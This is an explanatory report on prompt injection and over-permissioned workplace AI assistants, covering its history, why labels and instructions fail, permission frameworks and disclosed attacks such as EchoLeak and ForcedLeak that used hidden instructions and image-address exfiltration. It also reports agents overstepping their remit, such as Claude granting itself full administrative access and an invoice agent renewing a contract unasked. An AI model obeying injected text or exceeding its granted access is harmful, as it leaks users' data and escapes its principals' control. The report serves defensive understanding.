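# Prompt injection and over-permissioned AI assistants in the workplace: risks, defences and the evidence on staff training

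## What is prompt injection, and why do AI assistants obey text they were only meant to read?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will receive, and the model follows them, though neither the software's developer nor its user wanted it to. The text can be an ordinary email, shared document, web page or job applicant's CV. When an employee asks an AI assistant to read it, the assistant also follows the instructions in it.

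Prompt injection looked like a curiosity when chatbots could only chat. Companies have since connected assistants to mailboxes, file stores and calendars, and an attacker who can steer such an assistant may be able to use whatever access it has. The attack works, and still has no simple fix, because of what goes into the model and in what form.

### From a request to a summary

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it on a large amount of text, then on requests paired with good answers, so that the most likely continuation of a question is a useful reply. The model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it.

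A model's context is the text it receives at one time. In a business product, this includes the developer's standing instructions (what the assistant is for and which tools it has), the user's request, and any material the software has fetched to help with the answer. Fetching that material is called retrieval. Microsoft calls it "grounding" in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and lists the sources as the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches.

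An LLM can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. Developers get round this with tool calls. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search a mailbox or send a message, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The model then continues from there. An AI assistant here means an LLM-based application that reads an organisation's data for a user. When it carries out actions over several steps, people also call it an agent.

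Suppose an employee gives Microsoft's Copilot a harmless request, such as "summarise my unread mail". Microsoft's description of what happens next is a fair guide to how such products generally work. Copilot looks up relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface by which Microsoft's programs reach an organisation's mail and documents, and adds what it finds to the prompt. The enlarged prompt goes to the LLM, which produces a response. Microsoft says that before the employee sees anything, Copilot may look up more data, runs security, compliance and privacy checks, and generates any commands the application needs.

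Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise six unread messages, five from colleagues and one from a stranger. The stranger has no account at the company and no access to the assistant, but their message is now in the model's context with the employee's request, and the model will compute its answer from both. If the message contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may follow it. The summary might leave out a colleague's message or include a link the stranger chose. If the assistant has a tool for sending mail, the model might call it without anyone at the company having asked.

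The usual access controls do not catch this, because they check who may read a text, not who wrote it. Copilot reads only data that the user already has the right to read, which prevents an employee from using it to browse the finance director's files. But it can still read the stranger's email, because that email is in the employee's own inbox.

### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post about a demonstration that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had told GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. Willison (2022) pointed out that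 companies were already building products the same way, by combining their own instructions with text from outside. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users got it to publish its own instructions and to threaten the president.

Before Willison, the security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its later paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Willison (2025) has since credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term before he did, on 13 May 2022.

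In all these early cases the attacker typed straight into the application. This is direct prompt injection, and the developer has the most to lose, because their product misbehaves in public. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when someone other than the user writes the prompt, and named this indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into material that the application is likely to retrieve, without using the application directly.

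The researchers tested the attack on code-completion tools, their own test applications, and Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. In the Edge browser, a Bing Chat sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that a human visitor could not see still influenced the chatbot. The researchers also sorted the attacks by how the text arrives. The assistant may retrieve it from a website or code repository, an attacker may email it to the victim, or the victim may copy it from somewhere and paste it in.

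Greshake and colleagues repeatedly identified email assistants as a target. An assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages can leak that data without any human taking part. It could also send the injected text on to the next mailbox, as a computer worm does. A fair amount of this was forecast in early 2023, since few assistants could yet send anything. The researchers were also struck that an attacker needs hardly any technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

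Indirect injection is the main concern for employers. In the mailbox example, the employee is the victim and only made an ordinary request for a summary.

### The difference from jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, for example by explaining something dangerous. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion, and his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. Willison holds that there is no prompt injection unless the two are joined.

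The distinction between jailbreaking and indirect injection matters. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets an answer that its maker wanted to withhold. An indirect injection works against a person who is using the assistant properly, and it need not contain any request that a safety filter would block. For example, an attacker could use one to make the assistant forward a document, a routine task that is wrong here only because the request didn't come from the user.

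Usage of the term varies, however. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, noted in December 2025 that two standard references classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. One is the list of top risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for ranking website vulnerabilities, and the other is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. So a product advertised as "prompt injection protection" might screen what the company's own staff type but do nothing about incoming mail.

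### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the late 1990s. The analogy explains the problem well, but the standard fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection.

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. For example, a staff directory on a website might have a box for a surname. A careless developer might write a program that inserts whatever the visitor types into the middle of a command and sends the whole string to the database. The database uses punctuation to determine where the surname ends and the command resumes. A visitor who types suitable punctuation can therefore end the surname early, and the database will treat the rest of the typing as part of the command, which can expose the entire database.

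Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer's program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a surname. If someone types a valid SQL command, the database searches for an employee with that surname and finds none. This protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so a cleverer attack does not get past it.

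In 2022 Willison hoped for the same in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, but that injections through the data slot still worked. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that a parameterised prompt looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the LLM architecture of the time.

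Two slots did not help because the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens before it reaches the model, with labels to mark where each part came from. In the format OpenAI has published for its open gpt-oss models, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. An email that the assistant has fetched would normally arrive under the tool label. The label is only more text in the same sequence, although it looks a lot like the gap in a parameterised query. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output, and the training has an effect, but no separate mechanism enforces that priority the way a database enforces the structure of a command.

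Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to measure how much the labels matter inside the model. They put each passage of ordinary web text under all five labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier, which they call a probe, to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the probe could have learned only the effect of the labels.

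Next they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels in place, it identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers deleted every label, the figure fell only to 83%, so the style of the writing was apparently enough. The result most relevant to the mailbox came when they put text written the way users write under the tool label, where a fetched email would go. In one model, despite the label, the probe put the probability of "user" at about 88% and of "tool" at about 9%.

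This confusion also correlates with real failures. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data to an outsider (exfiltration), and the success rate rose from 2% where the probe had found the least confusion to 70% where it had found the most. This correlation does not prove that the confusion causes the failures, and probing requires access to a model's internals, which the makers of most commercial assistants do not give. Still, the confusion is the best available explanation of why labels help somewhat but don't solve the problem. The models seem to rely largely on how a text sounds, which its writer controls.

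### Can anyone fix it?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warns security professionals that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads them to expect a similar fix. His example is a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction. Databases distinguish data from instructions. He argues that an LLM has no such distinction, only the "next token", so it is very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

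David C hedges this claim, calling it "very possible" and elsewhere "a good chance". His argument is about how current LLMs work, so it applies to assistants bought today, but he offers no proof that every future design must share the flaw. He describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone without them can always hope to trick into using them on their behalf. He therefore advises reducing both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and being wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests considering that it may not be a suitable use for an LLM.

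The advice draws on the history of SQL injection. Many websites adopted SQL before their developers had dealt with the flaw, and about a decade of break-ins followed before better defaults took hold. David C fears a repeat as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. The precedent is, if anything, worse than he suggests. He writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, but in March 2024, after attackers had used such a flaw in a file-transfer product against thousands of organisations, the American authorities were still urging software makers to eliminate it, even though a complete fix was available.

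Few people in the field dispute that prompt injection remains unsolved, but they disagree about what follows from that. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025), and compared it to scams and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

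OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that prompt injection can be managed even though it remains unsolved. It compares an AI agent to a human customer service agent who can give refunds and whom customers sometimes lie to. His employer trains him but doesn't expect him to see through every lie, so it also limits the refunds he can give, whether or not he has been fooled. OpenAI wants to protect AI agents in the same two ways, by training the model to refuse most injections and by using ordinary software to restrict what happens when one gets through. In ChatGPT, for instance, a check is meant to detect when the assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, and then either block the transfer or show the user what would be sent and ask for confirmation.

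Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported results from July 2026 in which a single prompt injection attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. When the model was tested as a browser agent, the attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, which explains The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic was more guarded about an earlier model in November 2025, when it wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

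That caution still looks right. When the attacker had fifteen attempts at Opus 5 instead of one, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query. An outsider can send as many emails as he likes for free. Schneier, a veteran writer on security, says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

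The customer service comparison also has a weakness. A liar who fools one clerk may find the next more suspicious, but a firm's employees may all be using the same assistant on the same model, so a message that works on one mailbox has a fair chance of working on the others. The refund limit therefore matters more for software than for people, because it does not depend on anybody's judgement.

The NCSC and OpenAI are closer on that point than their headlines suggest, since both want ordinary software to limit the damage from a successful injection. They differ on how readily to use an assistant in the first place. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the same job, and building those. The NCSC would sometimes rather not use an assistant at all. It co-wrote guidance, published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) with agencies from the United States,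 Canada and New Zealand, that advises organisations with repetitive work to consider the full range of solutions before turning to AI agents. The lower-risk options it mentions include eliminating the low-value process altogether.

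## How do an assistant's permissions determine the harm an injection can do?

If an email contains an instruction to forward the company accounts, but the assistant can't send anything, the worst result is probably an odd summary. An employer that buys its assistant from Microsoft or OpenAI has little control over how the model reads an email, but much more over what the assistant can access, change and send.

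Programs misused their permissions on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. The standard account of the problem describes how one such program lost a set of billing records.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records.

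One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. The compiler did, so the debugging output replaced the bills.

The compiler had the right to access that file, although the customer did not. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's rights and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file, so he called it a confused deputy. He also thought that nobody had written a faulty line of code, as the compiler had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

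The obvious fixes were inadequate. A ban on writing to the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to use the billing file has no token for it.

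A stranger who emails an employee is much like Tymshare's customer, and the employee's AI assistant is much like the compiler. The assistant is easier to exploit, because the customer had to know the billing file's name, whereas an assistant with a search tool can find a file from a description. Tymshare's partial fix also has no good equivalent for assistants. It relied on the compiler keeping track of whose request it was serving, which an AI assistant, the NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy", can't do reliably.

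Capabilities, which are tokens that each grant access to a specific resource, can limit the harm an injection does. An assistant that holds a token for only one email thread can't open another, even if an injection misleads it. But this works only if the assistant holds few tokens and each grants narrow access. *Encrypted Prompt* (2025), which proposes attaching permissions to a prompt and checking the model's actions against them, concedes that its checks can't stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. For example, if an assistant may read private data, the checks won't stop an injection from making it do so.

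### Too many functions, too much access, too little supervision

OWASP calls permissions of this kind excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as the weakness that lets an LLM's unexpected or manipulated output do damage, whatever the cause, so it covers the model's own mistakes as well as attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company that involved no attacker. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

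OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the assistant has tools it doesn't need. A developer wants it to read documents, for example, and picks a plug-in that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** the systems behind the tools accept more than the task requires. A tool meant only to read a database may log in with an account that can also change and delete records.
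- **Excessive autonomy:** the assistant takes serious actions without anyone confirming them.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail but uses a plug-in that can also send mail. An injection could make the assistant forward sensitive messages to an attacker. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause: a plug-in that can only read mail, a read-only login to the mail service, and a rule that the user must review every outgoing message and press "send".

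These remedies differ in strength. The plug-in's safety depends on its code, whereas a read-only login means the mail service blocks all sending, even if the plug-in has a flaw. The review works only if the user pays attention each time. A read-only assistant may still leak data if it can display images from the web, a risk the example does not cover.

Excessive agency came sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of top risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it came third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. Earlier lists recorded practitioners' concerns, but for the new one OWASP also compared those concerns with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that experts and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive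 agency. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his claim is about incidents as well as opinion.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Developers often try to limit an assistant by telling it what not to do. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Santa Barbara study that appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, gives some idea of how well that works. It covered customer service chatbots on public websites, and mostly examined whether the software labelled each piece of text correctly. It did not measure how much company data a staff assistant can read, so it is a stretch for *What are AI's excessive permissions by default?*, a blog post by the vendor Paubox, to present it as research on excessive permissions.

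One study examined 17 plug-ins that over 10,000 websites use to run chatbots. Eight let a visitor forge earlier parts of the conversation, and most of those also let the visitor forge messages that seemed to come from the site's owner. Fifteen could copy text from the website into the chatbot's context without separating the owner's words from, say, customers' reviews. In experiments, when the attacker's text was labelled with the wrong source, the chatbot did unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases, compared with 0–25% when the labels were right.

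One of their experiments bears directly on permissions. The researchers built a replica of a shop's chatbot and gave it a tool that posted a notice in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, whenever a customer mentioned certain topics. They then tried to make the chatbot post a link in a different channel that the whole organisation could read. They tested 11 models with three versions of the developer's instructions, from lax to strict.

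Strict instructions worked against a different attack, in which an ordinary visitor asked the chatbot to write computer code, cutting the success rate from 10% to zero. They made no difference to attacks involving the Slack tool. An attacker typing as an ordinary visitor succeeded in 37% of attempts under the lax instructions, 38% under stricter ones and 37% under the strictest. These figures are averages, and the models varied widely, from OpenAI's, which almost never complied, to Google's, which always did. All of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date.

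The design flaw was that the tool took the channel name from the model, and the only restriction on that choice was a sentence in the prompt. In OWASP's terms, this is excessive functionality. If the plug-in's developer had fixed the channel in the code, a misled model could not have posted in any other. It might still have posted a bad link in the right channel, so the tool would also have needed a limit on links.

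Website owners are adding such tools quickly. The most widely used plug-in in the study introduced tools in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 had tools made by the website's own developers for jobs such as tracking orders.

### The lethal trifecta

OWASP advises giving an assistant the minimum permissions, which is right but doesn't tell a buyer which permissions matter most. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simpler test. He warned against any assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of communicating with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions and the outside connection lets the assistant send the private data out.

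In practice, it is easy to overlook that an assistant has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mailbox supplies the first two together, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Loading an image from the web can send data out, because the program requests the image from a server and the requested address can carry information. A link can do the same when the user clicks it.

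An assistant can leak data even through emails to its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could send such emails without asking. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, drew attention to research showing that these messages could contain external images. Opening such a message could therefore pass data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

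Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an assistant that can't read private data or incoming messages isn't much use in an office. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop injections from reaching the model, and OpenAI warns that they could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

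Vendors have generally responded to reported attacks by closing the particular route that the data took. That doesn't help a customer who connects tools from several suppliers, each reasonably safe on its own. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI assistants, makes such combinations easy. A customer might combine a tool that reads internal documents with one that fetches web pages, without any single vendor having approved the pair.

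The test covers only the theft of data, a large gap that Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An assistant that reads customers' emails and can delete customer records, but can't send anything outside the company, would pass. One injected email could still make it wipe the records.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers that case. It lists three properties, which it labels A, B and C:

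- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering anything, such as deleting a record or making a booking. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. If the job needs all three, the agent needs a person's approval or some other reliable check on what it does. The assistant that deletes customer records has all three, so the rule would not let it delete them unsupervised.

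In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

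An assistant can follow the rule and still do harm. Willison liked the rule at first, but then added a correction to his post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) as safe, and Willison pointed out that this combination can do damage even where no private data is involved. An example would be an assistant that answers public enquiries and updates the opening hours on a company's website.

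Relying on trusted senders offers limited protection, since a colleague may forward an outsider's email in good faith. Meta also says that the rule does not address less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in the assistant's reply, or users who approve a warning without reading it.

A more basic limitation is that both rules cover the kinds of access an assistant has, but not the amount. An assistant that can read one folder and one that can read every file in the company both have "access to private data". Meta therefore describes its rule as a supplement to, not a substitute for, least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs.

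### Why assistants at work can reach so much

Like Copilot, most workplace assistants start with the rights of the employee using them, and few employees know how much they have the right to read. Someone shares a folder with the whole department because listing individual names would be tedious. A sharing link created for a project keeps working after the project ends. People change jobs within the firm and keep their old access. Employees complain promptly about missing access but hardly ever about having too much, so the excess builds up unless somebody carries out an access review.

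For years, overly broad file permissions did less harm than they could have, because people rarely look through folders they have no reason to open. A salary spreadsheet in a forgotten project folder was fairly safe even if two hundred people could read it. An assistant's search removes that protection. It looks for files that match a request, so the spreadsheet can turn up even if the employee didn't know it existed. An injected instruction can trigger the same search.

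The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man therefore counts assistants connected to email, internal files, personnel systems and finance systems among the higher risks. It advises giving an assistant a specific task, such as "summarise approved documents", which it describes as lower risk than "access everything".

Even if nobody had more access than their job required, the same access would be riskier with an agent than with the employee. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The agent may conclude that renewal is part of the job, whereas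 an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because renewal was not in its rules.

OpenAI suggests judging an agent partly by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to decide. This is a better test than whether the agent has the same access as an employee, because an employee with access to ten thousand client files couldn't read them all in a morning, and would wonder why a stranger's email was asking them to.

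### The user's rights or a shared account?

Some developers give the assistant its own account, called a service account, with access to everything any user might need, so that they don't have to handle each employee's rights separately. OWASP lists this as a form of excessive permissions. In its example, a tool for reading the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's documents.

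An injection can do considerably more harm when the assistant works through a shared account than when it has only the user's own rights. Suppose a trainee's assistant follows instructions hidden in a malicious email. With the trainee's rights, it can give the attacker access only to what the trainee can reach, though that may already be more than the trainee needs. With the shared account, it may also be able to open the finance director's files, because the document store gives that account access to them. The only remaining barrier is whatever checks the developer has built into the assistant. If those checks are just instructions to the model, the attacker has already done most of the work of bypassing them by getting the model to follow the email.

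An assistant that uses a shared account is almost exactly like Hardy's compiler, which had a permission that its customer lacked. An assistant that acts with the employee's rights is closer to what Hardy called the companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority a user gives it by running it. Per-user rights therefore fix the compiler's problem, but they don't protect the employee from an assistant that follows someone else's instructions.

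For this reason OWASP recommends that an assistant use the individual user's rights, cut to the minimum the task needs. OpenAI also wants every agent to have an identity distinct from any employee's, so that the records show whether a person or an agent opened a file. The agent still acts on behalf of a particular employee, and its credentials cover one task and soon expire, so it doesn't have the access of the all-powerful account. OpenAI advises against giving agents shared or long-lived passwords and keys.

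### The same email and three assistants

Suppose an outsider sends an employee one malicious email. The expected loss is the chance that the assistant retrieves the email, times the chance that the model then follows the instructions in it, times the loss the assistant's permissions make possible. This calculation is illustrative, and no study has measured these figures in a real office.

The most limited assistant reads only the thread the employee has open and returns plain text. Employees seldom ask for help with a message from a stranger, so the chance of retrieval is 5%. The worst outcome is a misleading summary and £500 of wasted work. The next assistant can read the whole mailbox and load outside images. It often summarises unread mail, so the chance of retrieval rises to 60%. It could leak confidential correspondence, at a cost of £50,000. The most powerful assistant can also read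 shared files and send mail. It could leak clients' documents or send fraudulent messages from the employee's real address, at a cost of £1 million.

All three run on the same model, which follows the injection 1% of the time. That rate is within the range found in tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026, where injections succeeded between 0% (none in 720 attempts) and 19% of the time, depending on the model and its safeguards. Those tests used coding agents, not email assistants.

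| Assistant | Email retrieved | Injection obeyed | Loss then possible | Expected loss per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one thread | 5% | 1% | £500 | £0.25 |
| Reads the mailbox and loads outside images | 60% | 1% | £50,000 | £300 |
| Also reads shared files and sends mail | 60% | 1% | £1,000,000 | £6,000 |

The expected loss differs by a factor of 24,000 across the rows, although the email and the model are the same in each. Of the three numbers multiplied together, only the middle one depends on the model. Permissions affect the other two, because an assistant that reads more is also more likely to come across the attacker's text.

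If the company switched to a model that is ten times harder to fool, the expected loss from the most powerful assistant would fall from £6,000 to £600. Keeping the old model but removing the assistant's access to shared files and its ability to send mail would reduce the expected loss more, to £300. However, if the possible loss from the most powerful assistant were below £500,000, switching models would reduce the expected loss more than removing those permissions.

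Neither rule of thumb measures how much more harm one assistant could do than another. The mailbox reader and the most powerful assistant both have Willison's full trifecta, and Meta's rule would require supervision for both, though the latter puts twenty times as much money at risk.

Attackers also send more than one email. At a success rate of 0.6% per email (60% times 1%), a hundred emails would have about a 45% chance of at least one success against either of the assistants that read the mailbox. Against the assistant that reads one thread, the chance would be about 5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which isn't really true. A message that fails once is likely to fail again on the same model, while an attacker who learns from failure may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

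The average loss of £6,000 per email also understates the risk of using the most powerful assistant. Nearly all emails cost nothing, but a rare one can cost up to £1 million, which a small firm might not survive.

### What users allow when the choice is theirs

Developers and administrators set many of an assistant's permissions, but users can often widen them. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent shows an approval prompt before certain actions, such as running a command on the user's computer. A user who tires of these prompts can write a rule that allows some commands in advance, or turn the checks off.

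Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. This second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, and Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who allowed shell commands did so with an extremely broad rule.

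A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. The share of users with their own rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

These are software developers, who may be more confident with such settings than most office staff, and less patient. Some of them probably run the agent in an isolated environment where a broad rule can't do much harm, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those cases. Anthropic also published the data to support its decision to make "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check judges each action instead of the user. Still, the figures record how people had actually set their permissions, which is better evidence than a survey of what they say they do. They also show that an agent's permissions may change within a month of a company approving it.

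Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules until the user switches to another mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", because none of the 720 injection attempts against its latest models had succeeded with auto mode on. In a separate test of plainly dangerous commands, the automated check had let 11% through. Willison agreed that the check was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation. He responded by looking harder for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

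## What attacks on workplace assistants have been disclosed, and how often do criminals use them?

Indirect prompt injection has worked on products that companies use every day. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published at least nine such attacks. Seven were against Microsoft's Copilot, one against Salesforce's Agentforce and one against Google's Gemini Enterprise.

Researchers look for these flaws so that vendors can fix them, and a published flaw may never have hurt anyone. The evidence on how often criminals use prompt injection is much more limited, and consists mostly of scans of public web pages and lists of selected incidents.

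### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. It told Microsoft at the time but withheld the details until 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

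*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. An attacker could email an employee from any address. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant, and Copilot then retrieved it along with internal material. The email's instructions led Copilot to put internal information into the address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the attack needed no click.

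Copilot could draw on all its usual sources, including the employee's mailbox and Teams chats, but a single attack could leak only what was in the model's context at the time. That is much less than the whole mailbox, though it is likely to be what the employee was working on that day.

Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and restricted the sites from which the page could load images. Aim's researchers got round all three defences. They could also keep Copilot from listing the email among its sources, and that listing would have been the employee's best clue that a stranger's message had influenced the answer.

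Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. This is in effect Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia wants defences to look for this violation specifically, and Aim had such a product to sell, but the description still seems right. It places the fault in the combination of the outsider's email and the internal data, and a filter that examines only the email may find nothing odd in it.

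As far as Aim knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the vulnerability. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the attack the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit. Here, "real-world" means that the attack worked on a product companies were using, though it had no known victims.

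### ForcedLeak and GeminiJack

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build assistants that work with their customer records. In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on these assistants that started from the contact form on a company's website. Such forms feed enquiries into Salesforce as sales leads, so a stranger could submit text that the assistant would read when an employee asked it to deal with the lead. The assistant could also look up other customer records.

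The data could leave in a request for an image. Salesforce allowed such requests only to web addresses it trusted, but the registration for one of them had lapsed, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce has since recovered the address, and in September 2025 it began blocking its agents from sending output to any address not on an approved list.

In December 2025, Noma published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's own material and answers questions about it. The attacker's text could enter through a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved that text with the other results. The assistant could reach whatever the company had connected to it, such as mail, calendars and documents, and an image request could again carry data out. Google responded by changing how Gemini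 Enterprise works with its underlying search system.

One remedy in Meta's Rule of Two is to let the assistant read only what trusted senders have written. That is hard to apply in a case like ForcedLeak, because part of a sales team's job is to read messages from strangers. For that job, a company can realistically restrict only what the assistant may look up and where it may send the result.

### SearchLeak, ChatMate and CoSnitch

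Three more attacks on Copilot followed in the summer of 2026. Varonis, a data security company, published SearchLeak in June. Taler (2026) writes that an attacker could have used it to take emails, meeting details and the one-time codes that people enter after a password. An attacker who already had the user's password for another account could have got into that account by using the code quickly. SearchLeak needed one click from the user.

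*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a malicious document. A user who asks Copilot a question about the file unknowingly opens a channel through which the attacker can send further prompts, read Copilot's answers and decide what to ask next.

An attacker using ChatMate could look around before deciding what instructions to give, whereas one using EchoLeak had to write them all beforehand, with little idea of what the mailbox contained.

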